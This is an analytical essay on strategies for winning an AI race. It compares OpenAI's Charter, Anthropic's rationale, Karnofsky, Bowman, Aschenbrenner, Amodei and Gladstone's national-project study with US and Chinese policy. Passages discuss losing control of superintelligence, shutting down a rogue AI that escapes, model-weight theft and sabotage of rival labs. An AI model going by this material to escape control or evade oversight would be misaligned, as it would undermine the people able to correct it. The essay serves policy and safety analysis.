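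The promise came into question within about a year. While Microsoft was negotiating its 2019 investment, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put the clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. The *New Yorker* reported this in April 2026. In its account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember the exchange. The report draws on Amodei's own notes, according to Tech Brew's summary, and by 2026 Amodei was running a competitor.

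Amodei said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". That figure seems too high, because OpenAI could still have stopped its own work or lent its researchers to another project without merging with it. But an investor with the right to block a merger would probably not have welcomed either step.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI's Charter was still on its website in June 2026, and OpenAI has a legal duty to publish it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It could do this only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission.

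Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had fought the original restructuring plan, discussed the result in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded that November. He had expected less, and recalled that someone in the Delaware office had told the press it was an important concession. He would have preferred some of the Charter to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which is hard to change, but it isn't there.

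The duty covers publishing the promise but not keeping it. The memorandum also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control, but not before a change to the Charter.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five principles for OpenAI's work but left out the clause. He expected only periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside, though Altman did not withdraw the Charter. Still, a company that meant to keep such a demanding promise had good reason to repeat it. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to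 prepare.

The trigger has also become hard to apply. At a product launch that same month, Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said when asked about AGI that he personally thought "we're there". *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, reports the remark and objects that OpenAI had not shown that its new model met the Charter's definition. If Brockman is right, any careful rival with comparable models met the clause's two-year condition some time ago, yet OpenAI is still competing with all of them. It would be unwise to rely on the clause.

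### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

In February 2023, Altman still cited the clause in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, presenting it and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. The cap was meant to keep OpenAI from chasing unlimited profit and risking the release of something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Altman also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, and suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models.

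Three months later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that governments could create a joint project for existing developers to join, or agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. They thought that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

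This proposal assigns the job of dealing with other people's dangerous projects to an agency that would also inspect OpenAI. It does not rely on OpenAI's lead, but like the Baruch Plan, it would need a strong enforcer.

### Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company explained its strategy in March 2023 in "Core Views on AI Safety", which argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without access to such systems cannot study them properly. It also argued that a company at the frontier would have more influence on policy and industry practices. Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up the race, and that it had first used its early Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it.

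None of this requires a lead. A company that is level with two or three others can study the same dangerous behaviour as one that is six months ahead, and governments will probably listen to it just as closely. If alignment turned out to be impossible or nearly impossible, Anthropic planned to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI.

Anthropic has kept using this argument while changing the commitments that accompanied it. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the company's decision to drop a promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. He argued in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would have no real credibility to talk about risks if it stopped training frontier models while others continued. He may be right, but the same reasoning can justify almost any speed.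 A company can see exactly what it loses by falling behind, but nobody can measure how much it speeds up its competitors.

### Karnofsky's careful leader

Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2022, went further than the companies in describing what a careful leader should do with its AI. He disclosed a conflict of interest, as his wife is Anthropic's president. In essays from 2022 and 2023 he divided the task in two. A developer first has to build safe AI that is roughly as capable as a human, which he thought might be trivially easy or extremely hard. It then has to deal with the deployment problem, the risk that someone else releases a dangerous system even though safe ones exist.

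A lead of several months could help with both. The developer would use many copies of its AI systems for alignment research, which would make it easier for everyone to be careful. It would also have them look for evidence of danger, since a convincing demonstration might persuade careless developers to be careful. Safe systems could find and repair weaknesses in the world's software before a hostile AI exploited them, a kind of use Karnofsky called defensive deployment. As careful developers shared their methods and teamed up, they would outnumber the others, and a small lead could become large and keep growing.

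Outnumbering careless actors protects people only if defence is not much harder than attack. Numbers would not help if one hostile AI system could design a disease that a thousand friendly ones could not contain in time. Karnofsky thought such a problem was plausible but did not expect it by default.

In his account of how to limit dangerous projects, a few companies first adopt voluntary standards, agreeing not to release or scale up a model with certain dangerous abilities unless they can show that it is safe and secure. Companies that refuse find it harder to attract staff and customers. When governments decide to regulate, they hire the people who wrote the standards and copy their rules. The United States, perhaps with other governments, then enforces the rules abroad, using anything from the threat of sanctions to cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures".

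Karnofsky preferred not to talk about pivotal acts and thought things could go well without one. But his account ends much more harshly than it begins, with a cyberattack on a foreign laboratory that ignores American standards, which is sabotage even if the standards developed gradually. He pointed out that the United States has often imposed its will on other countries without a treaty. Most of those countries were much weaker than China, so the precedent is little evidence that this would work against China, the most important case.

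Karnofsky acknowledged that supporting any such company was risky because, until AI is actually dangerous, the company's leaders can nearly always argue that they must move as fast as possible today to stay relevant and do good later. He knew of no failsafe way for outsiders to judge whether they would ever stop.

### Bowman's "Checklist"

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote "The Checklist" in September 2024 as a personal view of what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to get right. He organised it around transformative AI, meaning systems that could replace people in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Before such systems arrive, he wrote, the company has to keep up with the frontier, learn how to keep early versions harmless, and prepare clear demonstrations of any danger. Once they arrive, the company would have them do most of the remaining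 safety research.

Bowman thought that by the end of that second stage the company must have completely solved the core problems of alignment, or something almost as difficult, such as making an AI reliably accept correction. It must also protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because he expected them to become one of the most sought-after resources in history. After that, he expected governments and other large organisations to be so heavily involved that the company would have few major decisions left to make.

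One reader who admired the openness of Bowman's essay objected that the security would come too late. Bowman's standard for early transformative AI would keep out all but the most sophisticated state attackers. But an AI that makes researchers more than five times as productive is what those states would most want to steal.

The same reader thought that leaving the last stage to governments was no plan. A government that inherited a solution to alignment might build vastly superhuman AI as quickly as it could. Officials would also probably ask people like Bowman what to do, so he needed an answer. The reader proposed stopping for some years at AI about as capable as the best human experts, once it could be trusted to take over the research. During those years, AI labour could improve data-centre monitoring and make agreements between countries easier to verify. This is a better last stage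 than Bowman's, but it depends on somebody being able to hold back every other project in the meantime.

### The steps each text states

The table compares these texts with the four steps of a complete plan. "Inferred" marks a step that a text seems to assume but does not state.

| Text | Gain a lead | Make it decisive | Stop rivals' dangerous AI | End the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' emails, 2015–2018 | Stated: reach AGI before Google | Inferred from the fear of a dictatorship | Not stated | Not stated, beyond keeping control from any one person |
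| Charter, 2018 | Stated: stay at the cutting edge | Not stated | Reversed: OpenAI stops itself | Not stated |
| OpenAI's posts, 2023 | Inferred | Not stated | Stated: an international authority inspects everyone | Not stated |
| "Core Views", 2023 | Stated only as being at the frontier | Not stated | Left to the world's institutions | Not stated |
| Karnofsky, 2022–2023 | Stated: several months would help | Stated loosely: a small lead may compound | Stated: standards, which governments enforce | Not stated |
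| "The Checklist", 2024 | Stated only as keeping up | Inferred from the value of the weights | Left to governments | Left to governments |

The gaps are weak evidence about what the companies planned in private. A lab that intended to shut down its rivals would have good reason to keep quiet, since Critch had warned that competitors who heard of such a plan would race harder. But the gaps do show what an AI company was willing to say publicly. From October 2024, Amodei wrote openly about using a lead, but he wanted a coalition of democracies to hold it.

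## The essays that turned a lead into a national plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a national version of the idea four months before Amodei. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. On 4 June 2024 he released "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. MIRI, by contrast, had wanted the first project to be careful and set no condition about its nationality. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis as his essays.

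### Automated research

His plan starts with AI that can do an AI researcher's job, which he thought could exist by the end of 2027. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he explains that he expected this job to be automated early because a researcher can read papers, think up experiments, run them and interpret the results on a computer, so nobody has to solve robotics first. He estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024.

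These researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, so Aschenbrenner expected a roughly millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. AI algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient every year, however, and even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of that progress into a single year, making them 100,000 times more efficient. He compared this to the whole step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

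Aschenbrenner argues this step of the plan more carefully than any other. He thinks the shortage of chips is the most serious obstacle, but colleagues at AI labs told him they could do most projects with a third to a tenth of the compute just by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. His friend James Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little if extra researchers are so useful, and suggested that the reason is a lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of the academics had been working on the wrong problems and couldn't see what the labs already knew.

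Aschenbrenner also considers whether new ideas become too hard to find. By his rough calculation, algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If algorithms a hundred times better let a lab run a hundred times as many AI researchers, and the next hundredfold improvement needs only ten times as many, progress can sustain itself. But this calculation attributes all the progress to the larger staff, when the labs' stock of chips also grew enormously in those four years. During a sudden burst of automated research, the number of chips would hardly change. The argument makes a large speed-up plausible, but tenfold is not the obvious figure, and Aschenbrenner himself says he is uncertain how far the speed-up would go.

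### Military superiority

Aschenbrenner offers much less evidence that better AI would give its owner power over other states. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of the series, relies mainly on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

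Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and the coalition only had to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He doesn't estimate how long any of this would take to invent and build. His only real-world example of missile defence is the response to an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles, a rate that would let through three of 300 nuclear missiles.

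The timing is also a problem. Building billions of drones would take factories, and Aschenbrenner expects older armies to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A lead of a few months could be decisive only if the leader needed little new hardware, for instance if hacking alone could shut down an enemy's forces. He raises this only as a possibility.

### A government project and an offer to China

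In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects attitudes in Washington to change as suddenly as they did in March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. He suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

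Aschenbrenner says he is predicting this project, not recommending it, but he also argues that it is the only sane option. He writes that no private chief executive should command what will be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that no company can protect it from Chinese spies. He trusts the American state because its checks and balances have lasted for centuries, and he includes generals' refusal of illegal orders among those checks. Yet in his chapter on China he warns that a robotic army would obey a dictator perfectly, which would end the risk of a coup. He doesn't explain why a robotic American army would be any more likely to refuse an order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the government takes over AGI development in this way, and proposes seven safety features for the project.

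Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use the lead it gains from the project to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. He doubts that two evenly matched countries could keep a treaty. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A country that broke an AI treaty with a secret crash programme might gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He therefore wants the United States to bargain only when it is clearly going to win.

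At that point it would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on AI with military uses. In return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs or attack them with superintelligence, and would share its peaceful benefits. He compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. American power would back the arrangement, and the project would develop ways to shut down any rogue superintelligence that escaped through someone else's carelessness.

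The Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and both kept them. The treaty mainly restrained countries that had not yet built a bomb. So the nuclear precedent, which Aschenbrenner calls the only path that has been shown to work, didn't work against the countries that matter most here. He concedes in a footnote that everyone will have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before the leader is permanently ahead, and the United States would be making its offer just when that incentive was greatest.

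*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner fails to consider a pause properly, is too pessimistic about international cooperation, and is too optimistic that AGI won't lead to nuclear war. The last two criticisms are related, because he assumes that China will not cooperate while it still has a chance of winning but will accept defeat peacefully when it has none.

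He says little about how the arrangement ends. Private companies would develop civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", while military uses would stay with the government. He doesn't say who would decide that the peril had passed, and sets no limit on how long other countries would have to go without superintelligence.

### Amodei's "entente"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is mostly about how AI could improve health and government and reduce poverty. His strategy for dealing with rival states takes up only a few paragraphs, and he calls it his current guess. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, develop the technology quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. He calls this an "entente", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research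 institute, which he said described roughly the same strategy.

The coalition would use its lead both to build "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

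Amodei wants democracies to lead chiefly because AI could make surveillance and propaganda far more effective. He doesn't explain how a temporary lead would become permanent, and writes only that democracies "may be able to" turn it into a durable advantage. Aschenbrenner's explanation is recursive self-improvement. Amodei can't rely on that as much, because he says in a footnote that AI's work on better AI will probably have less effect than people imagine. He thinks intelligence has diminishing returns and other factors soon become the limit. His coalition would therefore have to keep its lead largely through chips, allies and industrial strength, but a large country that can't buy chips can try to develop its own.

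It is also unclear what the last holdouts would have to stop doing. To "give up competing with democracies" could mean closing their AI projects, or only ceasing to challenge the coalition's military position. In that passage Amodei worries about autocrats with powerful AI and doesn't discuss what the coalition would do about an AI that nobody controls.

Amodei's offer would be worse for the Chinese government than Aschenbrenner's, which at least includes a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Amodei hopes that democracies will provide information channels that autocracies can't block, and imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A ruling party that expected this would have little reason to think the bargain would benefit it.

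The physicist Max Tegmark replied with *The AGI Entente Delusion*, which called the strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He also reported that some of its supporters privately used blunter names for it, including "hegemony" and "crush China".

### How the two plans compare with a pivotal act

| | Pivotal act | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
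|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any careful project that can build AGI first | An American government project with democratic allies | A coalition of democracies, working with private AI companies |
| Scope | One job: end the danger from other AI projects | Military superiority, then no rival superintelligence projects | Military superiority and the spread of democracy |
| Coercion | Enough force to stop every other project | An offer backed by overwhelming force | Withheld chips and benefits, backed by military strength |
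| Duration | Until people have solved alignment, however long that takes | Until the danger passes, with no stated test | Permanent, if possible |

Both essays propose seeking more power than a pivotal act requires. A project meant only to stop dangerous AI would not need to build more drones than China or encourage elections there. The extra aims also make the plan harder to accept for countries that might agree to a ban on dangerous AI but not to American leadership.

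The plans also differ in their order of events. MIRI wanted the first project to build the weakest system that could secure a calm period, and to leave anything stronger until then. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States builds superintelligence during the race and uses it to create the calm period. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believed, he has put the most dangerous step first. He knows the danger and would like a lead of about two years so the project can slow down at critical moments, but he still expects it to go from human-level AI to superintelligence in perhaps a year.

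### The dominance doctrine

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines and treat Aschenbrenner and Amodei as sources for one of them, the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, automated research can turn a small lead in AI into one that nobody can close, and the leader can convert this into a decisive strategic advantage and use it to neutralise its opponents. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" agree about the speed and power of AI but expect humans to lose control of it. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting one country defeat all the others.

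The dominance doctrine therefore depends on a fourth belief, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Amodei fits the doctrine only loosely, given his footnote about self-improvement. His company, Anthropic, has sounded more confident. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The deck was written for investors, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed.

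These beliefs can make people want to race even if they don't expect to win. If second place means permanent subjection, a country should race as long as it has any chance of winning. Amadori and colleagues observe that supporters rarely predict victory with confidence, and instead present their proposals as things America must do to improve its odds. A rival that accepts the same beliefs will also decide to race, which is why the paper *The Manhattan Trap* argues that these beliefs make the race self-defeating.

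### Gladstone's national project

In November 2024, a US congressional commission formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The following April, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published the most detailed public study of how one might work, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It draws on a year of research and more than 100 interviews, including with special forces operators, intelligence professionals and people at the leading labs. Many passages in the published version are blacked out.

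Harris and Harris want the United States to delay China's progress, secure its own labs against theft, and push on towards superintelligence only when the labs are secure. Everyone they interviewed agreed that a project of this size would use too much energy to hide, and their security experts said that defences alone would not be enough. American agencies would therefore have to disrupt Chinese AI projects "right from the beginning". Aschenbrenner would gain a decisive advantage first and then use it to stop rivals, whereas Harris and Harris would use sabotage earlier, to get and keep the lead.

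They found serious weaknesses on the American side. In November 2024 they toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let an attacker copy the company's most valuable model weights undetected, and said that they had gone unfixed for months. A former defence official judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs, and researchers at one lab joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab.

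Most of these sources are anonymous, and the blacked-out passages contain the details an outside expert would need to check. The claim that foreign states regularly steal model weights also comes from unnamed insiders. The finding about the data centre is easier to believe, because the person responsible for protecting it confirmed how long repairs would take. The general picture of poor security matches what Aschenbrenner had reported from inside OpenAI, although he and the Harrises probably share some contacts.

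Harris and Harris are less sure than Aschenbrenner that anyone could control a superintelligence. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of one at 10 to 80 per cent. Harris and Harris therefore want the project to start with the narrowest tools that would give America a lasting advantage, and to build a general superintelligence only when it is confident it can control one. They also want the government to keep the option of not building one at all.

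This brings them closer to the original pivotal act than either essay. The project would build limited AI for a specific job, including what they call "denial capabilities". The term seems to mean ways of disabling or blocking an adversary, since they list drone strikes and sabotage as denial attacks. But they have blacked out the description, so nobody outside can tell whether they have found an answer to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI weak enough to be safe will be too weak to stop everyone else.

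They look to nuclear weapons for lessons on who would command the project. They report that base commanders sometimes have authority to launch, subject to extra checks, so that they can respond quickly. The project could likewise let a few people make narrowly defined urgent decisions and leave the rest to officials with more democratic accountability. They also want overseers to speak directly to researchers instead of relying on executives. The Department of Energy would probably supervise, with companies doing the daily work. They leave open how many people must approve a decision and how to remove a compromised leader. They say these safeguards must exist before the project needs them, because a small group would be very hard to restrain once it controlled a superintelligence.

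### What theft does to a lead

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, without paying for the chips and research behind it. In the security chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner says the scenario that worries him most is China stealing an automated AI researcher just before the United States sets millions of copies to work. China could then start its own burst of AI self-improvement, which would erase the American lead. If China took fewer precautions, it might move ahead. The American project would also lose its time for safety work, because it could no longer slow down without falling behind.

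Harris and Harris think a theft could even put America behind the thief, which would have the stolen model, its own discoveries and the money it had saved. They conclude that America has "no lead for us to lose" until it secures its labs, and that faster American research may currently help China more than the American government.

Their reply, like Aschenbrenner's, is to put security first. He wants isolated data centres protected as heavily as the most secure military bases, constant monitoring of staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. Some people in the industry object that this would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that it is better to progress at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose the whole advantage through leaks.

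That comparison assumes that security stops every leak and that no leak would be stopped without it. How much the slowdown matters also depends on the size of the lead. Working at 90 per cent speed for two years loses about two and a half months of progress. A country two years ahead would keep most of its lead, but a country two months ahead would lose all of it.

Algorithmic ideas are harder to protect than the files that hold a model's weights. Aschenbrenner estimates that America's secret algorithms could soon be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power, and thinks that someone could explain the key ones in an hour-long call. RAND's report on protecting such insights points out that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a lab can keep weights in one guarded place. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares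 the task to Los Alamos, the secret town where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb and where spies worked despite the secrecy. It says that protecting weights from foreign states would take more security than anyone has ever achieved.

Putting security first also takes years. Research teams that spoke to Harris and Harris had provisionally concluded that no existing data centre could be made secure enough, so the project would need new ones with components that no Chinese supplier had made or handled. Some of those components were available only from Chinese suppliers. Both Aschenbrenner and the Harrises believed that superintelligence might arrive within a few years. If they were right, the United States might have to choose between building it in places it couldn't protect and waiting while others caught up. The Harrises' plan to delay China is partly meant to avoid that choice.

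If security fails, their fallback is for America to keep a much larger stock of chips, since two countries with the same model can still differ in how many copies they can run. This would help, but the gap in research speed would be smaller than the gap in copies. Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed research up only tenfold. If the same relationship holds at every scale, a country that stole the model and could run a tenth as many copies as America would still do research about two-thirds as fast. It would also have fewer chips for experiments, which might slow it down more.

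### Whether the race has a finish line

A lead can disappear even if nobody steals anything. Rivals learn from published research, hire experienced people, and benefit from knowing that something is possible. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs, though he warned that China could catch up. *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and acting as agents, including models that anyone can download. Strong AI has therefore spread despite American restrictions on chip sales, though this doesn't show that China has caught up with the best American models.

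On this view, no side ever wins outright. The leader reaches some level of AI and the others reach it a little later, but by then the leader has moved on. A side may gain a temporary advantage, but every side has to keep developing its AI.

Aschenbrenner would reply that recursive self-improvement widens the gap too fast for copying to close it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, says a lasting lead rests on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He considers such a change plausible at some stage. Aschenbrenner argues at length for the first assumption but much less for the second. He accepts that there must be a limit to how efficient algorithms can become, and that recursive self-improvement might produce only a large one-time gain.

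If automating research gives a one-time gain, the lead grows and then shrinks again. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster for one year, after which it returns to its old pace, and the leader automates six months before the follower. When the follower automates, the leader is five years ahead, measured at the old pace of research. The gap stays at five years for the next six months, while both are sped up. Then the leader's speed-up ends, and over the following six months the follower narrows the gap to half a year. The leader has a large advantage for some months, but even at its peak the gap is far smaller than the 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War example.

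A longer burst or a higher speed would widen the window. But unless self-improvement continues more or less without limit, the leader keeps its position only if it uses the window to stop the follower.

### "Then what?"

The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asked supporters of a race exactly what they would do with a temporary lead. Suppose America builds AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government sees that it works, declares an emergency and starts a crash programme. America could hack Chinese AI projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, license its AI to China to buy it off, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth and do nothing. Gwern suspected that most people who want a race haven't chosen any of these. Governments usually prefer an easier stopgap, which here would be to do nothing.

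Gwern also rejected the answer that the AGIs will think of something. A cleverer adviser will not help if the government already refuses to carry out every workable plan. John von Neumann's proposal to attack Moscow could in theory have maintained American nuclear supremacy, but nobody was ever going to carry it out. Gwern thought that as soon as the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects, they should have asked what would follow their own success.

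Aschenbrenner has a better answer than Gwern expected. The United States would offer China safety and a share of the benefits in exchange for ending its superintelligence projects, and would enforce the agreement. But if China refuses, the United States has to either attack a nuclear power or let China's projects continue, and he doesn't say which it should do. An attack could work in theory if, as he claims, superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but that claim has less evidence behind it than any other part of his plan.

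Amodei's answer is more gradual, and the lead may not last long enough for it to work. Winning over one group of countries after another could easily take longer than the year or two that Gwern allowed. While the coalition grows, its adversaries can keep working on their own AI, slowed only by the shortage of chips. If they finish before they are isolated enough to want the bargain, the coalition would have roughly the options on Gwern's list.

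The second part of Gwern's challenge is harder for both writers. Even if they have a good plan for what to do after winning, someone else will carry it out. Aschenbrenner wants a government project whichever administration is in office, and Amodei admits that his strategy needs "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to reward and when to threaten. A president who had just won the race might decide that a defeated rival deserved no share of the benefits, or that stopping its next project was not worth a war.

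## What government documents commit to

Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed plans that only governments could carry out in full. The United States and China have published many AI strategies, orders and regulations since 2017, most of them meant to put their own country ahead. That can mean several things. Leadership means having the best AI or the strongest AI industry. Dominance means that other countries depend on the leader's AI or can't challenge it. Denial means slowing a rival by withholding chips, models or secrets without using force. Prevention means stopping anyone from building dangerous AI, which was the purpose of a pivotal act.

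### China's targets and America's chip controls

China set its goals first, in July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for civilian and military researchers to share their work. The plan directs what ministries and local governments fund, though it is not a statute. It sets no goal of building superintelligence and contains no measures against foreign projects, and none of its targets requires anyone else to stop developing AI.

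Five years later, the United States moved to deny China advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips and needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and expected to refuse most applications.

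Anyone who wilfully breaks the US export controls on chips to China can go to prison for up to 20 years. Officials justified the controls by saying that China could use the chips to develop weapons and commit human rights abuses. They did not mention the danger that an AI might escape its makers' control. The rules also don't forbid China to build any particular kind of AI, so a Chinese lab that reaches the frontier with fewer or worse chips does not violate them by doing so.

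### Leadership as Biden's officials defined it

About two weeks after Amodei published his essay, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) declared that America "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The memorandum warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help, and that foreign states were almost certainly trying to obtain American work.

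The memorandum therefore told agencies to help bring foreign AI experts to the United States and to consider frontier AI when planning new computing facilities. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the points where foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. These orders bound federal agencies but not companies, whose safety tests with the government remained voluntary. Biden's successor could also replace the memorandum at will. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

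The Biden administration partly explained what it wanted a lead for. It would judge success by American technological pre-eminence and by American leadership in building "effective global norms" through institutions rooted in international law, which is well short of world domination. The memorandum's public text does not explain what America would do if a rival ignored those norms. A classified annex covers "countering adversary use of AI", which might range from exposing automated propaganda to disabling a foreign data centre.

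### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a bipartisan commission that advises Congress made 32 recommendations. The first, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission described AGI as AI that equals or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Amadori and colleagues call superintelligence.

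The commission compared this programme to the Manhattan Project. It suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. But Tong noted in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments.

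A freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the commission wanted a militarised race on the basis of "threadbare evidence". The recommendation also goes no further than acquiring AGI, so it leaves open Gwern's question about what the winner would do next.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) says the commission's mandate is to "monitor, investigate, and report", so the commission cannot create or fund anything itself. Two of its members were still making the case in February 2025, when Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China and little interest in regulating the AI industry.

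### A worldwide chip rule that never took hold

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended export controls on advanced AI chips to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let 18 close allies buy the chips with few limits but capped sales to most other countries, including India and Switzerland. China and Russia remained cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, which earlier chip controls had not covered.

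The rule was binding, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

This rule came closer than any other American regulation to controlling who in the world could train the most advanced AI. But it was meant to control where large AI systems were built, and it set no limit on how capable they could become. American companies could have kept training models of any size in the United States.

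### What Trump's officials mean by dominance

Trump replaced the language of leadership with that of dominance. His executive order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

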